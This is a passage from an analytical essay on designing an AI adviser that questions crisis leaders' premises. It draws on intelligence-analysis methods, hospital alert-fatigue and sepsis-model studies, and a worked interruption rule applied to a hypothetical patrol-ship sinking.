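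A wargame at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, reported in February 2026, went better. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, by Weist, Kepley and Musgrove in Small Wars Journal, describes how a language model "analogous to GPT-4.1" decided the result of each turn, using doctrine manuals, orders and tables of weapon effects loaded beforehand. In the third turn, a battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model estimated that the battalion would keep 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%, which the staff found far too optimistic.

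When they asked for its reasoning, they learned that it had applied the full effects of the available artillery, attack helicopters and close air support (aircraft striking enemy troops near friendly ones). The staff had been assuming, without noticing, that all this firepower would make only a marginal difference. They reran the turn with different inputs:

| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
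|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The staff's hidden assumption therefore accounted for 20 points. The rerun showed only which inputs the AI's answer depended on, although Weist and colleagues say it proved that the AI's logic was sound. Asking the same AI again cannot show that 75% is realistic. The staff, rather than the AI, identified the assumption, by asking why the AI's number differed from what they expected.

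The AI had the weapon tables in its files, while neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. These two anecdotes involve different models, but they suggest that a system will more easily expose a premise that conflicts with material it has than one that leaves something out. The patrol ship's adviser would need the telemetry and maintenance records before the crisis, and someone would still have to ask what was missing.

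When staff at the college described every friendly action in detail, the AI's results consistently favoured the staff's side. A short prompt with the main effort and key tasks gave results they considered more realistic.

### Two procedures from intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have procedures for finding premises that nobody has questioned, and software can follow them. One is the key assumptions check. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models generate hypotheses, describes it as identifying and stress-testing the implicit assumptions behind an analysis. Analysts usually begin by writing down the conclusion they are working from. They then list everything that must be true for it to hold, including anything unstated. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it and what would show it to be false. Finally, they keep the assumptions that would overturn the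 conclusion if they were false, and watch for evidence against them.

In the patrol ship case, the conclusion is that a rival submarine sank the ship. That requires that the ship sank, that the explosion the trawler reported was the ship, that the blast came from outside the hull, and that a submarine was within range. The cell believes the ship sank because it went silent, but a broken radio would explain that too. Nobody has any evidence that the blast came from outside. An adviser that reported only these two gaps would have told the cell something useful without claiming to know what happened.

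The other procedure, analysis of competing hypotheses, compares whole accounts of events. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it, and *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* presents it as an eight-step method and "a surprisingly effective, proven process". The steps are:

1. List the possible hypotheses.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against them.
3. Put both in a grid and mark whether each item fits or conflicts with each hypothesis.
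4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Rank the hypotheses, preferring those with the least evidence against them.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name future observations that would change the ranking.

Heuer put the hypotheses in columns, but the later layout test by Dhami and colleagues favoured rows, so the grid for the patrol ship has them in rows. Suppose the navy's seabed sensors recorded no torpedo, the ship sent no distress call, and its crew had reported a fuel leak that nobody repaired.

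| | Explosion reported | Fire alarm 11 minutes before silence | No distress call | No torpedo on sensors | Rival silent | Unrepaired fuel leak | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attack | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | 2 |
| Engine-room accident | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Fits | 1 |
| Old mine | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | 1 |
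| Radio failure | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | 1 |

The account that everyone in the cell accepts ranks last in the grid, although the grid can't show which of the other hypotheses is best. If the sensors weren't working that night, all four hypotheses would tie, so the cell should check the sensors first. The grid also shows that the rival's silence doesn't help to choose between the hypotheses, since the rival might be silent under any of them.

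Counting conflicts can discard useful evidence, such as the fuel leak. A leak is consistent with every hypothesis, including an attack, so step four would probably remove it from the grid. But ships with fuel leaks are more likely to catch fire. Suppose that such a leak is three times as common among ships lost to accidents as among ships lost to attacks. After the fire alarm, the leader's odds of an attack against an accident were 9:4. If the leak counts as independent evidence, the odds fall to 9:12 and the probability of an attack drops from 69% to 43%, which makes an accident more likely than an attack.

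### What happened when analysts used the grid

Testing has given little support to the claim that the method is proven. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to learn the method in a half-day course or to use whatever approach they liked. The analysts then used 12 pieces of evidence and the size of each of four fictional tribes to judge which tribe a captured man belonged to. The trained group did no better, with 9 of 25 choosing the most probable tribe, compared with 8 of 24 in the other group.

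The training did help with parts of the task. Of the 25 trained analysts, 23 identified all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 of the untrained analysts, and 20 considered which items best separated the hypotheses, compared with 8. But only 3 trained analysts took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 untrained ones. The method has no step for considering how probable each hypothesis was to begin with, which mattered a great deal in this task. Most trained analysts also ignored the instruction to rely only on conflicting evidence, and 9 reached a conclusion inconsistent with their own scoring.

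Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that among the same analysts, the trained group gave probabilities that were less coherent and slightly less accurate. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), law students judged a criminal suspect with or without the method. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so the method had no bias to correct. The students who had learned it also failed to apply it properly.

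An older experiment with 24 people, which Dhami, Belton and Mandel review, is more relevant to a leader with a fixed premise. The method reduced confirmation bias in people without analytic experience, but it did not appear to make anyone more willing to switch hypotheses.

Software could avoid some of these failures. It can apply the same scoring rule to every cell, include base rates, and use likelihood ratios instead of a count. But none of these experiments tested a grid built by software, and the participants had not already told allies which tribe the man came from. The evidence justifies requiring an adviser to name rival accounts and the evidence that distinguishes them, but not choosing between those accounts by counting conflicts.

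### The "Chief Skeptic" and Iraq's weapons

Woolley and McConnell, two retired officers at the Command and General Staff College, propose an AI "Chief Skeptic" in *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Its main job would be to doubt. It would ask for the data behind confident claims, reject phrases such as "it's likely" in favour of percentages, and make leaders consider competing hypotheses. They assert that, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it would have "systematically dismantled" the case that the country had weapons of mass destruction. In their view, the rival hypothesis that Saddam Hussein was bluffing explained the lack of concrete evidence far better.

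They offer no test of this, and the history suggests that they are too confident. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes from inspectors in the 1990s, so analysts expected to find little even if the weapons existed. In Heuer's grid, a lack of evidence would have fitted both hypotheses. An analyst who was 90% sure of the weapons, and thought a search was twice as likely to find nothing if there were none, should still have been 82% sure after one failed search. More failed searches would have lowered this further, but the inspectors returned only in November 2002.

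Some of the evidence was also false. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball had described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. An AI that believed his account would have counted it against the bluffing hypothesis. "Bluffing" was not quite right either, because Iraq's government publicly denied having the weapons while Saddam wanted Iran to remain unsure. A system can only compare the hypotheses on its list, and the true one was odd enough that it might have been left off.

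A Chief Skeptic might have done more good on the aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA believed they were for enriching uranium, while experts at the Department of Energy thought they were for rockets. A grid would have shown that the tubes were weaker evidence of a nuclear programme than leaders were claiming. That would have been worthwhile even if the intelligence agencies had not reversed their judgement. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure, concluded that better analysis would have made them less certain but would not have changed their minds.

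But the State Department's intelligence bureau had already made this challenge. Its dissent on the nuclear programme appeared in the October 2002 intelligence estimate, alongside the dispute over the tubes, so an AI that found the flaw would have been repeating an objection the government already had in writing. Woolley and McConnell themselves write that the decision to confront Saddam came first and that the intelligence agencies then worked to justify it.

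## Deciding when a challenge is worth an interruption

An adviser that checks premises will find more weak ones than a crisis cell has time to discuss. If the patrol ship's adviser raised every gap in the evidence as it found it, the ministers would soon stop looking at the screen. Hospitals have had this problem for decades with prescribing software that constantly warns doctors about their orders.

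### How often doctors dismiss alerts

To override an alert is to dismiss it and go ahead as before. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46% to 96%.

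*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that doctors at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Most of the alerts weren't useful. Only about one in ten concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert. Doctors told the researchers that they often expected an alert and selected a meaningless reason to dismiss it.

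This is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts after many have proved irrelevant or false. It could come from having too many alerts to sort through at once, or from seeing the same alert for months. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared the two explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly launched reminders didn't fade over time.

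These comparisons are between clinicians, so something else about those who received many reminders could explain part of the gap. Still, they give a crisis adviser good reason not to repeat a challenge the cell has already considered, unless the evidence has changed.

### When an override is the right answer

A high override rate can mean that doctors are ignoring good advice or that the advice is bad. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged from 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 drug-interaction alerts overridden by the 62 primary care providers who overrode most often. Even in this group, 68% of the overrides were appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure. Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides carried a sixfold risk of harm from the drug.

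A blood pressure alert for patients with chronic kidney disease shows how much an override can hide. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the alert's use in a trial across 15 clinics. It appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart, with a drug order already filled in, and the doctor could not continue without accepting it, deferring it or giving a reason for refusing. Of the 1,243 times it fired, doctors overrode it 742 times and deferred it 182 times.

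They chose these reasons for the 742 overrides:

| Reason | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 |
| Other | 81 |
| Will order different dose | 11 |

In 88% of the overrides, the doctor promised to check something or talk to the patient first. Some typed comments gave good medical reasons for refusing, such as a previous severe reaction to the drug. Others objected to the timing: "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

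Doctors may have picked some of these reasons just to close the window, as happened in Alabama. But the alert changed what doctors did, even though they usually dismissed it. Those who saw it ordered what it recommended in 49.9% of cases, often by placing the order themselves later, against 34.6% in a comparison group whose doctors never saw it. A head of government who dismisses the accident message and then asks an aide to check the telemetry would also be counted as overriding it.

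Acceptance also depends on who receives the alert and what they already know. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) examined warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Doctors accepted 62.6% of the 2,361 alerts, but the acceptance rate varied widely by department.

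| Department | Alerts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 75 | 96% |
| Inpatient | 462 | 86% |
| Orthopaedics | 371 | 69% |
| Family and internal medicine | 1,008 | 48% |
| Rheumatology | 112 | 43% |

The counts for all ten departments add up to 2,361, so these percentages are shares of alerts. Other percentages in the paper are shares of 2,842 responses, because a doctor could respond to one alert in several ways. The paper's most important comparison includes doctors' 51% override rate when the patient had taken such a painkiller before. That is a share of responses, and as a share of alerts the rate was 60%.

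When the patient had never had one of these painkillers, doctors accepted 96% of alerts. Emergency doctors probably write more first prescriptions and primary care doctors more renewals, which would explain some of the gap between departments, but not all of it. Primary care doctors were still more likely to override alerts after the researchers adjusted for earlier prescriptions.

A doctor renewing a prescription often has evidence against the alert, because the patient has already taken the drug without trouble. A crisis cell that has talked about "the attack" for twenty minutes may feel just as sure, but the talk has produced no evidence. Massmann and colleagues suggest letting doctors "snooze" the alert for a year. Snoozing a challenge until new evidence arrives would make more sense for a crisis cell.

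### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Positive predictive value is the share of challenges that turn out to be right. It depends on how often premises are false, the share of false premises the system challenges (sensitivity), and the share of true premises it leaves alone (specificity).

Suppose that 2% of leaders' premises are false, and that the adviser has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Out of 1,000 premises, 20 are false, and the adviser challenges 18 of them. It also challenges 10% of the 980 true premises, which is 98. Only 18 of its 116 challenges are right, or about 15%. In general:

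positive predictive value = (sensitivity × share false) / (sensitivity × share false + (1 − specificity) × share true)

If specificity rises to 99%, the false alarms fall from 98 to about 10, and about 65% of the challenges are right. Raising sensitivity helps far less. If an adviser caught all 20 false premises but still had a specificity of 90%, only 17% of its challenges would be right. Developers who want leaders to take challenges seriously should therefore reduce false alarms first.

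They could also have the adviser check only the premises most likely to be false, such as those a cell adopted within minutes based on a single report. If 20% of those were false, even the original adviser would be right in 69% of its challenges.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have learned this arithmetic from software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, released a model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

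Epic had reported much better results. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore partly learned to predict what clinicians already suspected. An adviser trained on past crises in which leaders dropped a premise could have the same flaw and raise mainly doubts leaders would have had anyway.

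The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still wrong. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. They set each system's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and 13% to 26% of alerts were right.

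The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where its specificity was 96%. But only 20% of its alerts there were right, because only 1.8% of patients had sepsis. In Oregon, specificity was 88%, but 26% of alerts were right because sepsis was more than three times as common. An AI adviser's accuracy elsewhere may therefore be a poor guide to how often its alerts will be right for a new buyer.

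An alert system's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count its alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays without showing clinicians the results. When they counted each stay once, 14.5% of the alerts were right. But the model updates its prediction every 15 minutes, and when they assessed its predictions hour by hour, only about 4% of the positive ones were right. A crisis adviser that reassesses the premise every minute would also look more accurate if its developer counted each crisis once.

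Muting repeated alerts reduces interruptions but can also silence correct alerts. Wong and colleagues found that silencing the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert greatly reduced the number of alerts without making them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues did the same, the model was little better than chance at identifying patients with sepsis, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts. This is another reason to snooze a challenge until the evidence changes rather than for a fixed time.

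### A rule for interrupting

Positive predictive value doesn't settle when to interrupt, since a challenge with a 15% chance of being right may be worth hearing before a missile launch but not before a press release. The decision also depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the premise is false, *L* the loss that the leader would avoid by updating in time, *u* the chance that a sound challenge makes the leader update enough to change the decision, and *C* the cost of the minutes lost. The interruption pays only if the premise is false and the leader updates, but it always costs time. The adviser should therefore interrupt when:

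*p* × *u* × *L* > *C*

In the patrol ship case, suppose that each lost minute does one unit of harm, discussing the challenge takes four minutes, and striking an innocent rival would do 1,000 units of harm. These values are made up, and a government would have to choose its own. After the fire alarm, the probability of an attack was 69%, so *p* is 31%. The best available figure for *u* is 34%, the share of cases in Berger and colleagues' pooled data in which people switched to an AI's correct answer. The expected benefit of the discussion is 0.31 × 0.34 × 1,000, or about 105 units, compared with four units of harm from the delay.

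The rule as it stands is too permissive. With these stakes, it would justify interrupting whenever the chance of a false premise exceeded 1.2%, and at that level about 80 challenges would be wrong for each one that was right. It treats a wrong challenge as a mere waste of four minutes, when in fact the leader might believe it. Let *v* be the chance that a wrong challenge persuades the leader and *H* the harm if it does, such as a submarine sinking a second ship after the cell has stood down. The rule becomes:

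*p* × *u* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *v* × *H* + *C*

In Berger and colleagues' data, people switched to the AI's wrong answers 20% of the time. If *H* is 300 units, the right-hand side is about 45, so the adviser should still interrupt, but the break-even probability rises from 1.2% to 16%. Under the lower estimate of the fire alarm's strength, which left the leader 82% sure of an attack, *p* is 18%, only just above the break-even point.

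This threshold is only slightly higher for a leader who is hard to persuade. Halving both *u* and *v* raises it only to 17%, because a stubborn leader ignores wrong challenges as well as sound ones.

The decision the cell is about to make matters much more. Suppose the cell has ruled out a strike and is only choosing how many escorts to send, and that sending escorts after an accident would waste just 10 units. The expected benefit of the same message is then about one unit, which is less than the four minutes are worth. The adviser should send the finding to the staff instead of interrupting the meeting, then interrupt if someone proposes a strike again.

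The rule also leaves out how one interruption affects the leader's response to the next. Suppose a needless challenge made the leader 30% less likely to accept a later one, the same drop that Ancker and colleagues found for each extra reminder to doctors. The chance that a sound challenge succeeds would fall from 34% to 24%. When the fuel leak then came to light and raised the probability of a false premise to 57%, the expected benefit of challenging the premise would be 58 units lower. Doctors' responses to reminders are a poor guide to the exact figure, but losing the leader's attention could easily do more harm than the minutes an interruption takes.

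### Tiers of urgency and the retiring of bad alerts

Hospitals try to protect clinicians' attention by sorting alerts into tiers, so that only the most serious ones interrupt. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* describes this as one of the most important ways to reduce overrides, but reports no consensus on how many tiers there should be. The most striking evidence for tiers is a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe interaction alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the hospital without them. The 100% rate is suspicious, though, and may mean that the software didn't let clinicians refuse.

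Calling an alert serious isn't enough to ensure that people heed it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts in the "very severe" category. One combination of blood thinners accounted for half of these alerts.

Pharmacist review worked much better at the same hospital. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of these recommendations. The pharmacists may have been persuasive because they were people, because they spoke up so rarely, or because they had filtered out the bad alerts.

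A crisis adviser could use a similar channel for its lower tier, sending most doubts to a duty officer. The officer could ask whether the seabed sensors were working that night without taking any of the cell's time. The adviser would use the top tier, interrupting the meeting, only for challenges that pass the rule for the decision at hand. A doubt could move between tiers as the evidence or the proposed action changed.

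Some alerts should be removed altogether. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic caused nearly half of all overrides. Reviewers attributed four of the eight most persistent problem alerts to regulation, because the hospital needed them to show that it was complying with a rule. Governments could easily create the same problem by requiring an adviser to state every doubt for the record. A written log would meet that requirement without interrupting anyone.

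At Mayo, whoever proposes a new alert has to report on its value within three months. Reviews have to continue after that, because a sound alert can become unreliable without any change to the software. Warnings about isolating infectious patients surged in April 2023, around the time that Mayo ended universal masking, and a technical team found no errors in the alert's logic. An adviser's baseline for normal submarine activity could become outdated just as suddenly if the rival changed its patrol routes.

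Override rates are a poor basis for deciding which alerts to retire, because doctors often override alerts that still influence them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends also looking at the reasons for overrides, response times and what happened to patients afterwards. For a crisis adviser, the most useful thing to record would be whether each challenged premise turned out to be false.

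### Are crises too rare for any of this?

A head of government may face only a few crises in a term, far fewer than the thousands of alerts a doctor may see in a year. One could therefore object that leaders will never see enough challenges to tire of them, and that there will never be enough cases to calculate a positive predictive value.

The objection about fatigue is weak. Ancker and colleagues linked lower acceptance to repetition and the number of reminders per visit, and found no sign that people needed months of exposure to a new reminder before they tuned it out. A crisis can also multiply alerts quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while patient numbers fell by 35%, and the University of Michigan paused the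 alerts after nurses complained.

Interruptions also take longer in a crisis meeting than on a ward. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a hospital system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds each. Leaders need longer than that to consider whether a ship was attacked. Three needless challenges of four minutes each would use up 12 of the cell's 40 minutes. Even one false alarm may do damage, as Israel's did a few months before the 1973 war. The staff around a leader may also use similar software every day and bring their habits into the crisis.

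The objection about base rates is much stronger. The 2% in the worked example is an assumption, because nobody has counted the premises leaders have adopted in crises or measured what share were false. Estimating it from famous cases would give far too high a figure, since historians write more about crises that governments misread. Specificity is just as hard to establish. To be 95% confident that an adviser wrongly challenges no more than 1% of true premises, testers would need about 300 true premises in a row without a false alarm. No government has 300 comparable crises to test the adviser on, so most of the cases would have to come from exercises and historical records, which may not resemble the next crisis.

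This rules out reporting a challenge as "65% likely to be right" based on a test record. The interruption rule can tolerate more uncertainty, because the adviser only has to judge whether the probability is above or below a threshold. With the values used here, the adviser doesn't need to know whether the chance of an accident is 31% or 57%, since both are well above the 16% threshold. At 18%, which is close to the threshold, the adviser should have the duty officer check the sensors before it interrupts anyone.

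## Choosing the wording, the reasons and the role the system speaks in

An adviser that interrupts a crisis meeting may have less than a minute of the ministers' attention. In that time they have to understand which assumption is in doubt, judge whether the doubt is serious and know what to do about it. Whether they manage this can depend on how the adviser presents its finding.

### A weak and a strong message about the patrol ship

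Suppose the adviser has found the engine-room fire alarm in the telemetry. The seabed sensors show no torpedo, but nobody has checked whether they were working. A weak version of the challenge might read:

> The current hypothesis may be wrong. The anomalies in platform telemetry are inconsistent with hostile action. Confidence is 0.31. I recommend investigating further before proceeding.

Nobody in the room can judge "anomalies" without knowing what they are. The message also overstates them, because some ships lost to an attack would have had a fire alarm too. It names no alternative, so the attack remains the only explanation anyone has described. The adviser means 0.31 as the chance that the premise is false, but a minister could easily read it as the adviser's confidence in its own warning and ignore the message. The call for "further investigation" would have the cell stop everything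 for an unknown length of time.

A stronger version takes a little under a minute to read aloud:

> You are treating this as a submarine attack. A fire alarm went off in the engine room 11 minutes before the ship went silent, and the seabed sensors show no torpedo. A fire and explosion on board would explain both, though not why the crew sent no distress call. An attack is still more likely than not. If you were 90% sure of an attack, the alarm should bring you down to about 70%. That figure is rough because few similar sinkings are on record. The sensor station can tell you within five minutes whether its equipment was working. If it was, an attack becomes unlikely. Until the station reports, I recommend holding the strike and making no further public accusation. The frigates and the fleet alert can stay as they are.

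The message opens with the premise because people who have been saying "the attack" for twenty minutes may not have noticed that they are assuming there was one. Stating the premise also lets the leader correct the adviser. If the cell has already considered an accident, someone can say so, and nobody needs to read the rest of the message.

The adviser cites two events that an officer can look up, then gives one possible explanation for them. It could also have mentioned other explanations, such as an old mine or a broken radio, but a list of possibilities is easier to dismiss than a single definite explanation. The others can go in a note to the staff.

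The confidence figure depends on how confident the leader already was. The same alarm that takes one minister from 90% to 69% should take another from 60% to 27%, so telling the second minister "about 70%" would raise their confidence when it should fall. An adviser that doesn't know how sure the cell is should ask, or give both examples. The 70% also doesn't account for whether the sensors were working, and a blank record from broken equipment wouldn't be evidence of anything.

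A good check is quick and could change the decision. Suppose working sensors miss one torpedo in ten and never report one that isn't there. A blank record would be ten times as likely after an accident as after an attack, so the leader's odds of an attack would fall from 9:4 to 9:40, or about 18%. The leader, who wanted to be 85% sure before striking and 30% sure before keeping the fleet on alert, could drop the strike and begin to relax the alert. If the sensors were broken, the leader would stay at 69% and have lost five minutes. Asking the rival's navy might be just as quick, but the navy would deny an attack whether or not there had been one.

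In the last two sentences, the system asks the cell to delay only the two steps it could not easily undo, because people tend to hear "this may have been an accident" as "call everything off". A leader can agree to that delay without recalling any ships.

### Telling ministers how sure the system is

The most direct evidence on what senior officials want from such a message comes from Britain. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ asked Hughes, Carter and colleagues to study how intelligence produced with AI should reach national security decision-makers. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), they interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials dealt with a fictional threat to an election, using output from an invented AI classifier.

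The officials scrutinised the AI's findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to work out their causes, and they wanted support from sources that did not depend on AI. They thought an AI finding could justify an investigation but not, on its own, high-stakes action.

These preferences suit a premise challenge. "The ship had an accident" is a claim about causes, which a minister who doubts the machine has good reason to reject. "A fire alarm went off" reports an event that an officer can look for in the ship's log, and once it is found there, it is ordinary evidence that doesn't depend on trusting AI. Asking for a phone call to the sensor station also falls on the investigation side of the officials' line, while asking the cell to stand down would not.

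Technical language also shut officials who didn't know about AI out of parts of the discussion, while those who did led it. One of those shut out did not feel "confident enough to make a decision". Hughes and colleagues recommend a main assessment that anyone can understand, with technical detail for those who ask. The officials also considered it essential to have an expert in the room to answer questions, and wanted short briefings before major decisions. In a crisis with 40 minutes left, they would need to have been briefed already.

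On confidence, Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical measures in stages. Analysts would reduce error rates and information about the training data to the model's accuracy and past consistency, then combine those two into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would feed into the two scales British analysts already use, one for how likely a judgement is and one for how solid its basis is.

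A premise challenge needs to state the likelihood separately from the evidence behind it, even though a single rating is easy to read. A 31% chance of an accident gives the leader a much stronger reason to check the sensors before acting if it is based on an educated guess than if it is based on hundreds of similar sinkings. For the patrol ship, there is also no past consistency to rate, so the system should give the number and admit that it is rough. Any claim about testing has to be true, because people such as the West Point cadets give more credit to an adviser described as well tested.

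The standard British vocabulary could keep leaders from noticing the challenge at all. The Probability Yardstick, the official scale for likelihood, uses "unlikely" for chances of roughly 25% to 35%. An adviser that followed it would interrupt the meeting to say that an accident was unlikely, even though 31% is nearly twice the threshold at which the interruption was worthwhile. Giving the likelihood of the premise instead hardly helps, since a fall from 90% to 69% takes an attack from "highly likely" to "likely". Most listeners would hear no change, but the fall rules out the strike for the leader who wanted to be 85% sure. The adviser should give the numbers along with the words.

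Sixteen officials in one exercise are a small basis for a general rule, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they were being observed. The researchers also expect officials to ask for less reassurance as AI becomes familiar. The exercise took place in January 2024, so some of this change may already have happened.

### Reasons a leader can check

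Giving reasons can make military personnel more willing to act on a machine's output. The main evidence is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the study of 2,015 Israeli personnel that found algorithm aversion in targeting decisions. Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler had earlier suggested, in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, that personnel might either defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because AI has limitations and nobody is clearly accountable for its mistakes. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with it.

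In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was clearest for strikes that would cause a lot of collateral damage.

More detailed information changed this. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post about the study, the detail was three points of source data, shown with the strike scenarios in the second experiment. Shereshevsky writes that it eliminated the gap between human and AI sources, while *Black Box Warfare* claims only, in its abstract, that explanations reduced the aversion. Both can be true if the remaining gap was too small to detect. If the detail appeared only in the second experiment, other differences between the experiments might also explain part of the change.

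Another reader of Schneier's post picked out of the paper an awkward contrast between the experiments and reports from Gaza. Many operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, which looks like automation bias. The experiments and the reports could both be right, because a person who knows researchers are watching and has only a few cases to judge may be far more careful than an operator with a long queue of targets. Shereshevsky himself calls the research a single study with clear limits.

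A bigger uncertainty is whether these findings apply to a crisis adviser that argues against using force. The participants were deciding whether to trust a machine enough to kill people, and they became warier as the likely harm grew. The patrol ship's adviser gives a reason not to strike. Leaders would be slow to accept that reason if they demand more proof from machines in general, but would welcome it if they demand more proof before any killing. The experiments did not separate these two motives.

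Closing the gap with human officers is also not the same as calibrated reliance, because people who trust an AI more after seeing its reasons may also follow it more often when it is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the same kind of advice came with an explanation, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily have been due to chance.

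The explanations were heat maps laid over chest X-rays to show which areas had influenced the model. Some highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have revealed the model's bias, but the clinicians mostly failed to use that clue. A heat map describes the model, so a clinician has to know a fair amount about such models to spot a problem from one. Source data is evidence about the situation itself, as a fire alarm recorded in a ship's log is evidence about the ship. This is a reason to hope that source data would protect leaders better than heat maps protected clinicians, but neither study tested that.

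A fluent explanation may be worse than none. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by He and colleagues in which 306 people judged loan applications with help from an AI. Some could question a language model about the AI's reasoning, and its natural, persuasive answers increased their trust even when the AI's prediction was wrong. The paper also reviews a study with ten participants, in which some people took the explanations at face value and others dismissed them when they clashed with what they already believed. A leader convinced of an attack could likewise dismiss a well-written paragraph about engine fires.

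Checkable evidence can still mislead if the adviser leaves out evidence against its view. A third reader of Schneier's post objected that people can look at the inputs a system shows them but can't tell whether they are seeing all of them. The strong message therefore mentions the lack of a distress call, which is the best argument against an accident. Including one fact against its view doesn't prove that the adviser has shown everything, but an adviser required to include one has to look for it. Staff can then compare the fact it chose with the full record.

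### Objecting by assignment

Governments have often appointed someone to argue against the prevailing view, as Israeli military intelligence does with its devil's advocate. An AI system seems well suited to the job because it has no career to protect. It could do it whenever a crisis cell meets, so no one would have to decide whether the premise deserves a challenge.

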